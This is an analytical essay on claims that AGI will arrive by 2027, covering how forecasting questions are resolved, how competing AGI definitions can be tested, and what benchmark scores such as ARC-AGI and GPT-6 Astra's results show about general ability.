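# Testing the claim of AGI by 2027: benchmark evidence and resolution criteria

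## Claims of AGI by 2027 and how forecasting questions are settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers have used the term for about two decades without agreeing on how broad the ability must be or which humans to compare it with. Since 2024, several researchers and companies have named 2027 as a date for AGI. That is soon enough that people can hope to check the claim, most obviously by using AI systems' scores on published tests. Before any score can count, someone has to settle what would qualify as AGI, who decides, and on what day. Forecasters have conventions for this, and some claims about 2027 fit them better than others.

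### What people have claimed about 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in his book-length essay "Situational Awareness", published on 4 June 2024, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The seminar abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) summarizes his argument. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) a year, which together multiplied effective computing power by about ten each year. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks, a gain he called "unhobbling". If all this continued, a second jump of the same size would arrive around 2027.

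Aschenbrenner described the AGI he predicted in more than one way. In Situational Awareness, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* describes a model as smart as PhDs or experts that works beside people as a colleague, something like a drop-in replacement for a remote worker. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists a narrower version among its takeaways, a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Kannegieter's critical reply, *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), takes him to mean technology that automates complex knowledge work at or above human level. These versions differ in the range of work AGI would have to do.

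Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers that phrase because he finds "AGI" imprecise. The company described powerful AI as a system that can match or exceed the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface a person uses for digital work, work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections.

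A month later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe their own work as a detailed scenario with quantitative predictions, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In the scenario, this sequence begins in March 2027 with the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

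The group has since published its own forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They meant roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their views shifted most because of an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

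Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, used a lower threshold for AGI, which he called "minimal AGI", in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (11 December 2025). StationLM's *Google DeepMind* quotes him defining it as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He distinguished this from full AGI, which would cover the entire range of human cognition, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

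Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% probability by 2028, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that estimate, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also called it premature to declare AGI achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. On 25 November, after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, he shortened his timeline, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported. Inc. Russia gave the new figure as 65% before 2028, but its report omitted the word "minimal", so readers could easily mistake the figure for a forecast of much more capable AI.

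These claims all refer to 2027 but otherwise have little in common. For each claim, the table gives an example of a system that would impress most people but still fall short of what the author described.

| Claim | Stated confidence | When | A system that would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "strikingly plausible" | by 2027 | A chatbot that answers exam questions at PhD level but cannot hold down a remote job |
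| Anthropic, March 2025 | "expect" | late 2026 or early 2027 | An agent with the all-round ability of a typical office worker |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | none; a scenario | March 2027, for the superhuman coder | A strong general assistant that programs like an average engineer |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "likely", absent a deliberate slowdown | during 2027, for the superhuman AI researcher | A superb programmer that still needs people to choose its experiments |
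| Legg, November 2026 | 65% | before 2028 | A superb programmer that fails at mental tasks most adults manage |

Demis Hassabis and Legg, who founded DeepMind together, define AGI differently. Hassabis reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, up to devising a theory like general relativity. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away. He and Legg could disagree about whether a system that began operating in December 2027 was AGI, and each would be right by his own definition. People also mean different events when they talk about AI timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists six, including the first system with some particular capability, the first impact on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions can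 no longer change the outcome.

### Predictions, probabilities and scenarios

The claims also differ in how firmly they were made. Anthropic's comes closest to a plain prediction because the company said what it expected and roughly when. If no such system exists by the end of spring 2027, its expectation was wrong.

Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which leaves a 35% chance that it won't. Its absence by then would count somewhat against his judgement without refuting it. Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" is harder to test because one reader could take it to mean a 20% chance and another 60%, and no outcome would show which of them had understood him.

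A scenario describes one course of events in detail so that readers can think it through, and its year need not be the one its authors think most likely. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, had just moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the event is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. So for at least part of the time that people were citing *AI 2027* as a forecast of 2027, one of its main authors expected a closely related milestone a year or more later. By November 2026 the group's forecasts had returned to 2027, but that is a newer claim based on its own evidence.

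Readers tend to treat all of these forecasts as promises. Mowshowitz accepted much of the November update but still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. In *AI #194* (thezvi), he told readers not to mistake such predictions for assurances, and to be prepared for life to still look mostly normal in 2029.

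Conditions get lost in the same way. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a question that omits this condition tests a claim that nobody in the group made. The forecasters were also urging companies to pause or slow down. If the companies did so and 2027 ended without the system, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

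### How a forecasting question works

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets turn loose claims into questions that someone can declare settled. The question text is the short sentence that forecasters see, and the resolution criteria below it are the written rules for what makes the answer yes or no. The criteria usually name a source for the facts. A resolver, which may be a person, panel or platform, applies the rules and announces the outcome. Events after the closing date do not count.

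A recent case from mathematics shows how much the details below a forecasting question's headline matter. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof. According to VentureBeat, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude on 20 November 2026. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step mechanically. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct. A week after the release, peer review had barely begun, and the Clay Institute still listed the problem as open.

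Suppose a platform had asked, "Will anyone prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November 2026?" If the criteria accepted a proof checked in Lean, the resolver could have answered yes on 21 November. If the criteria relied on the Clay Institute's list, and the list had not changed by the end of the month, the resolver would have had to answer no. Both resolvers would have applied their rules correctly to the same facts. A forecaster who read only the headline would not have known which criteria applied.

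### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check whether a question is worded clearly enough by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future event, measurement and document. The question passes if she could answer it at once, and fails if she would first have to ask what a word means. More evidence can't fix a question that fails, since she already has all the evidence there will ever be. For example, "Will the Clay Institute's website list the Riemann hypothesis as solved at noon GMT on 31 December 2026?" passes, but "Will mathematicians accept the proof?" fails because she would have to ask which mathematicians, and how many.

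Someone could foresee how AI will develop and still be unable to answer "Will there be AGI by 2027?" For example, she might foresee that in September 2027 a company will be using a system internally that does all its programming and most of its research but still fails some mental tasks that an ordinary teenager can do. The company will keep the system secret until March 2028. To answer, she would need to know which definition of AGI is meant, because the system may satisfy the AI Futures Project's milestones but fails Legg's definition. She would also need to know whether a system the public has never seen counts, whether several programs working together count as one system, and whether "by 2027" means by the first day of that year or the last, since people read it both ways.

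Replacing "AGI" with an author's own description makes a question easier to settle, but still leaves gaps. For "as smart as PhDs or experts", the person settling the question would need to know which experts, and at what tasks. For Anthropic's "most disciplines", they would need a list of disciplines to count. Legg has partly addressed this problem by proposing a two-stage test, The Decoder reports. The system must first pass a suite of all the cognitive tasks people typically do. Teams of people with full access to its workings then search for months and must find no weak point. People could carry out and observe both stages, but they would still need to know who picks the tasks and the teams, how many months the search lasts, and whether one silly mistake fails the system.

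The automated coder raises a different difficulty. Its definition depends on which a company would choose if it had to pick between its engineers and its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. A clairvoyant might still know the answer, but an ordinary person resolving the question could not look it up. A usable question therefore has to pass the clairvoyance test and also have an answer that leaves evidence an ordinary person can find.

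### Why question writers turn to benchmarks

Test scores are appealing largely because they leave a record. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Its designers usually choose tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems and away from messy real work.

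A harness is the software that runs a model through a test and sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so a forecasting question that names only the benchmark could resolve differently depending on which harness is used.

The question "Will a model score above 90% on this benchmark, in this harness, by this date?" is precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it with almost no clarification. The difficulty is in deciding how the score bears on the claim. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it used METR's time horizon to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and the group had to decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues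 reported that Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

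## Definitions of AGI and how far each can be tested

The people who popularized the term "AGI" used it to name an ambition and didn't set a threshold that a test score could meet. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a group of researchers planning a book in 2001 wanted a name for the field's original aim of giving machines the full range of human intelligence. By then, people were also calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence". Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but almost nobody had noticed.) Researchers and companies have since proposed several definitions, which require measuring different things.

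### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). To test an AI against this definition, someone would list the kinds of work people pay for, have the AI do samples of each, compare the results with those of human workers, and add up the value of the work in which the AI did better.

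Each of these steps requires a decision that the Charter leaves open. For example, "most" could refer to jobs or to pay. Suppose an economy consists of six clerks who earn $30,000 each and four surgeons who earn $100,000 each. An AI that outperforms every clerk but no surgeon beats humans in 60% of the jobs, which account for only 31% of the wages. It would count as AGI only if "most" refers to jobs.

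Another open choice is whether the AI must be doing the work or only be able to do it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint that proposes a method for judging AGI definitions, points out that it is hard to establish that an AI could do a job before anyone has deployed it. The main argument it gives for using work as the measure is that AGI would matter to society largely because of its effect on work, so the Charter measures something people care about. The main argument against is that economic value isn't a mental ability. For example, a firm may replace an employee with a system that does the job worse at a tenth of the price.

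Small differences in wording can move an economic forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys put a 50% chance of the full automation of labour at 2116, although many readers would take the two for the same event.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can handle, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. A chess program can therefore be superhuman without being closer to AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers put the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI". They thought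 "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

The DeepMind researchers tied their levels to percentiles of human performance. They described what a good set of tests would need but did not build one. Anyone asking whether a system will reach Competent AGI by the end of 2027 would have to choose the tests and the people to compare it with.

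In March 2026, a DeepMind group that included Legg published "Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework". Fortune (2026) reports that the paper identifies ten mental faculties, among them perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing AI systems on all ten. This narrows down what to test, but someone would still have to add a rule for combining the ten results before they could be used to answer a yes-or-no question.

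*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of a total "AGI score", and a system counts as AGI at 100%.

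On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned ten out of ten points for mathematics, ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about new problems and four for working memory. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what they have newly learned.

This definition is much more specific than the Charter's. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly leave out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, and they compare a system with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people. But they list tasks without a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can assess a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, which should keep the definition from going out of date. As a result, two assessors in December 2027 could use different questions and reach different scores. They might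 disagree, for instance, about whether a model that saves notes to a file and rereads them the next day has long-term memory, and because the definition requires a score of 100%, that disagreement alone could decide the outcome.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns to do things it wasn't prepared for. Suppose two programs reach the same score in an unfamiliar game, one after ten attempts and the other after ten thousand. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, even though a test of final performance would rate them equally. His benchmarks therefore use puzzles that people find easy and that a system can't solve from memory. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, an AI enters a game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

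A resolver would still have to choose a measure of efficiency, such as the number of moves, the amount of earlier training or the money spent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that even spending is hard to compare between people and models. The foundation's test runs of Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. It paid its human testers the equivalent of roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted. But ARC Prize notes that most of this fee was for people's time and willingness to take part, and suggests that the energy their brains used is a closer equivalent to the cost of running a model. Chollet's definition also has no agreed level of efficiency at which a system becomes AGI.

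The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a particularly demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

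Much of the difference between the 2050 forecast and the forecasts for 2027 could come from their different standards for AGI. An expert could expect Legg's minimal AGI next year and still think AI will take decades to outdo the best judges, therapists and diplomats. Settling a question that uses the institute's standard would require a list of the occupations and a way to rank the people in each, and it isn't obvious how to rank therapists.

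### Choices a question writer has to make

Six choices affect the answer, whichever definition a question writer starts from. One is the reference group, the people whose performance sets the bar. Legg's minimal AGI uses typical people, Hendrycks and colleagues use well-educated adults, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses professionals near the top of their field. The choice matters because a system could draft contracts better than most adults but worse than nearly every lawyer.

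The range of tasks a definition covers matters as much. An AI that outperforms people in 95 of 100 occupations meets a definition that requires "most" occupations but not one that requires "every" occupation. A looser word such as "many" lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks after seeing what the system does well.

Definitions also differ on autonomy. OpenAI's Charter requires it, and "Levels of AGI" grades it on a separate scale. Aguilera Briones observes that neither Hendrycks's definition nor Chollet's specifies whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model might answer exam questions about running a shop correctly and still run one badly. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question, and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

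Whether an AI counts as AGI can also depend on its cost. The definition used in the surveys with a median of 2047 requires machines to work better and more cheaply than people, while the Charter's definition doesn't mention cost. An AI that does an accountant's job slightly better but costs ten times the salary would therefore fit the Charter's wording but not the surveys'.

The Charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, so a strict reader could require robots that outperform plumbers and nurses. Hendrycks's framework and the Forecasting Research Institute's bar avoid this problem by excluding all or nearly all physical work.

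Finally, the writer has to decide whether one system must do everything. The Charter refers to "systems", so a company could plausibly meet its definition with one model for mathematics, another for office software and a third for conversation. Hendrycks's framework scores one system at a time, so three specialists that each do well on a third of the abilities it tests would all get low scores.

### How the combining rule changes the result

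A definition with several abilities needs a rule for combining them, and two sensible rules can give opposite answers. Suppose a test battery scores ten abilities from 0 to 100. Profile P has 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, so its mean is 90. Profile Q has 85 on all ten, so its mean is 85.

| Rule for AGI | Profile P | Profile Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 90 | passes (90) | fails (85) |
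| Every ability at least 80 | fails (one ability at 0) | passes |
| At least eight of the ten abilities at 80 or more | passes (nine) | passes (ten) |

P passes with a mean of exactly 90, so it would fail if the rule required more than 90 instead of at least 90. It would also fail if the battery's designers gave the missing ability 20% of the total weight, because its weighted mean would then be 80. Q scores 85 on every ability, so its mean is 85 whatever the weights.

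A mean lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. That may be reasonable for an AI that will only do self-contained tasks, but it is a poor rule for an AI meant to replace an employee if most jobs need the missing ability. If P's zero is for long-term memory, for example, P would start each day with no memory of the day before, however strong its other abilities.

Hendrycks's framework avoids the problem only at its official threshold of 100%. A system can reach that score only with full marks on every ability, so requiring a mean of 100% is the same as requiring a minimum of 100%. Below that threshold, the mean and the minimum can differ. If a later model earned full marks for everything except long-term memory storage and still had zero there, its AGI score would be 90%, and its profile would be exactly P. People who saw only the 90% might reasonably think it was almost AGI. The choice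 of rule doesn't change the result for GPT-5, which reached 80 out of 100 on only three of the ten abilities and fails all three rules in the table.

### Testing the definitions on GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a useful case because informed people gave conflicting verdicts on it within days of its release. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia suggested that AGI had arrived, without naming a definition or a test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September by the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The tests range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to benchmarks for robotics and driving. The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

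The report separates direct tests of Astra from weaker evidence, such as the results from earlier GPT models used for the imitation game. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, it also labels estimates and abilities for which no comparable test was found, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a failed one. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra AGI.

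The AGI Society also had to decide which results to credit to Astra. Within days of the executives' remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalize and check it. The AGI Society treated the proof as evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, not of what Astra can do alone. The proof would count in full under a definition of AGI that allows several systems.

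The results most relevant to OpenAI's own definition are for office work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow with many steps. Astra took about 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. These percentages measure how much of each test Astra completed, not how it compares with a human worker, and the tests cover a small part of the economy. The results therefore don't settle whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, although a score of 41.4% hardly suggests an AI that outperforms people at most work.

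In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester concluded that AGI has arrived. Diario TI reports that its analysts judged Astra by its learning, collaboration and ability to build tools. They conceded that what Astra learns lasts only for one session and that its collaboration is still unreliable, and they assumed that people would supervise it closely. Because they used their own criteria, their verdict of "competent" AGI doesn't show where Astra would fall on Google DeepMind's scale, even though it sounds like a rating on that scale.

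The same concession about learning counts against Astra under Hendrycks's definition. Huxiu similarly observes that Astra invents useful notation while solving a problem and then discards it, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next. If both are right, Astra would lose points for long-term memory storage and fall short of 100%, however well it did on the other nine abilities. It would also have trouble meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's bar, because it would miss that bar by failing at just one occupation that depends on remembering clients or cases from month to month.

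Astra has its strongest case for AGI under Chollet's definition. It scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. These figures measure speed of learning, which is what Chollet cares about. But the benchmark's organizers warned that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules. In Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, a researcher named Walsh argues that the benchmark covers one specific part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

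A Huxiu article argues that Astra isn't AGI because, if it were, the dispute over it would have stopped. This argument holds only if AGI is defined very strictly. A system that surpassed every professional at everything would satisfy nearly all the definitions, and the dispute would probably end. But a system can meet Legg's standard or Hendrycks's long before that, while people who use stricter definitions go on objecting. Disagreement is to be expected in the years when AI meets the easier definitions but not the harder ones, and several of the forecasts for 2027 fall in that period.

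### A method for scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones offers a more systematic way to compare definitions, called DAF-AGI, which has five criteria. A definition should lead to a test whose outcome competent people would agree on. It should require breadth across kinds of task, and fix those kinds in advance. It should state whether the system must act autonomously. It should specify the people or standard the system is compared with. Its meaning should stay stable, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains if a system is judged to meet it, and who may certify that result or change the definition.

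The preprint sorts definitions of AGI into families by what they count as achieving it, and rates each family high, partial or low on each criterion. It gives no total score because a total would hide where the definitions differ.

| Family of definitions | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
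| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones then tests the families on a typical strong claim, that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim passes only under the family that counts performance on chosen tasks. It fails under the definitions of DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet. Under the economic family, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing labour on a broad scale. It also gets no verdict under a sixth position, which holds that no single definition is possible or desirable.

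The result is less surprising than it looks, because the claim is about performance on chosen tasks, and the author described that family loosely enough to include it. The claim and Hendrycks's definition both use the phrase "well-educated adult" but lead to opposite answers. The claim requires an AI to beat the adult at many tasks, while Hendrycks's definition requires it to match the adult across all ten abilities. Two people could therefore agree on the reference group and still disagree about AGI because they combine results across tasks or abilities differently.

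Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, sorted them into families, scored them and wrote the claim, and that nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same scores. At least one score shows why a check is needed. The Charter gets only "partial" for autonomy, and the stated reason is that it leaves its position unstated, but its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". Another scorer might still choose "partial" because "highly" is vague, but would probably have corrected the reason.

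The evidence is also old. The claim failed on Chollet's definition because the best competition entry in 2025 solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the newer version make it much less certain that the systems of late 2026 would fail. Under Hendrycks's definition, Astra's apparent trouble with long-term memory suggests that the claim would still fail.

### Whether a forecast needs an agreed definition

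Some people think that more evidence will never settle what AGI is. In a preprint, Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent people keep disputing because the terms both describe and evaluate. "Intelligence" is much the same, because calling a machine intelligent is partly praise, and people differ over which abilities deserve it. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the term meets all of Gallie's conditions and predicts only that better AI alone won't end the disagreement.

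The history gives this some support. A survey of the technical literature two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers claimed in 2023 to have found "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model, critics mostly accepted their account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* adds that ideas of intelligence vary between places and periods. The dispute over Astra was similar. Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, and says several of the tasks Gary Marcus requires look more like superintelligence. Marcus says Nvidia's chief executive offered neither evidence nor a definition.

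The argument, if taken too far, would rule out a "no" as well as a "yes". In Information Age, a critic named Johnson doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. If that is her reason, she can't show that Astra falls short either, and can conclude only that the question has no answer yet.

A forecast needs a stated definition of AGI, even if people disagree about whether it is the right one. Economists disagree about what poverty is, but they can still forecast how many people will live on less than a given sum per day and check the figure later. Similarly, a forecasting question can stipulate that "AGI" means a score of 100% on Hendrycks's ten abilities, with a named assessor and a fixed set of tests. People who reject that definition can still forecast the event. Aguilera Briones allows for this by treating forecasting as a separate purpose.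 The preprint's criteria are meant for public verdicts with legal or financial consequences, while a forecaster might accept a narrower definition if it followed a measurable trend.

A stipulated definition is enough to settle a question, but the answer applies only to that definition. If the definition differs from what the claimant meant, the result doesn't test the claim. For example, a 100% score on Hendrycks's scale would be weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to expect an AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. And if the headline is still "Will AGI exist by the end of 2027?", many people will apply the answer to whatever definition of AGI they already had in mind. A question writer can reduce that risk by putting the stipulated criterion in the headline and asking separate questions for definitions that are likely to give different answers.

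## What a benchmark score shows about general ability

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, someone has to show that a particular system meets it. For most of the claims about 2027, part of the evidence will be benchmark scores. An argument from a score to AGI has four premises:

1. The system can do the tasks on the test.
2. Those tasks measure the ability they are supposed to measure, such as reasoning or learning.
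3. The abilities tested represent the whole range that AGI requires.
4. A system with that range, at that level, is AGI.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, can be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They should be at least that sure that the system is AGI, because it could be AGI even if this test doesn't show it.

### The rise of ARC-AGI-2

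ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of the argument because AI systems went from failing nearly all of its puzzles to solving nearly all of them in about sixteen months. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people average about 60%.

In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists a score of 95.0% for Astra.

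The scores are fairly strong evidence that current models can do these puzzles. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so Astra's 95% reflects favourable conditions. But four other models in the same table score between 89% and 93%, so Astra's result is unlikely to be a fluke. It is much less clear what ability the puzzles measure.

### Whether the tasks measure the ability

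Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to tests of language models. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark.

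About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so the benchmarks people cite today may be better or worse. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

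Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as a worked example. Researchers use it to test multi-step reasoning, but a model also has to understand the wording and get the arithmetic right, so a wrong answer may not be a reasoning error. Right answers can also mislead, since models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original ones were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they want more justification before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

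### Practice and different routes to the same score

Exposure to a test can raise a model's score in several ways. The model may have memorized the answers or trained on many similar problems. Its developers may also have tried many training methods and kept the ones that raised the score, which can fit the model to the test even if the model never sees the questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes François Chollet's version of the objection, which is that enough training data can make a model skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason.

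OpenAI's results suggest how much exposure to test material in training might raise a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop.

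ARC's designers keep their test puzzles hidden, which makes it hard for a model to memorize the answers. Developers can still practise on similar puzzles, and they had a reason to, since all four major AI labs were reporting ARC scores for their models by the end of 2025. Scores on the next version give some idea of how far the skill carried over. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The drop is surprisingly large if ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn unfamiliar things. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to explore and work out the goal, and a model could be bad at both while being good at inferring rules from examples.

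A person and a model can also earn the same score in different ways. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main new method of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for each puzzle. Most people probably look at the grids until they see the rule. ARC Prize found that in ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept track of objects and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went along, while the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline had no scratch pad.

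How a system reaches an answer matters because it affects performance on the next task. Suppose two children both answer 56 when a teacher asks for 7 × 8. One can multiply, and the other has memorized the table as far as 7 × 10. The teacher can tell them apart by asking for 7 × 13.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld a firm judgement while the models tended to give confident answers. A test of clear-cut cases would not have shown this difference.

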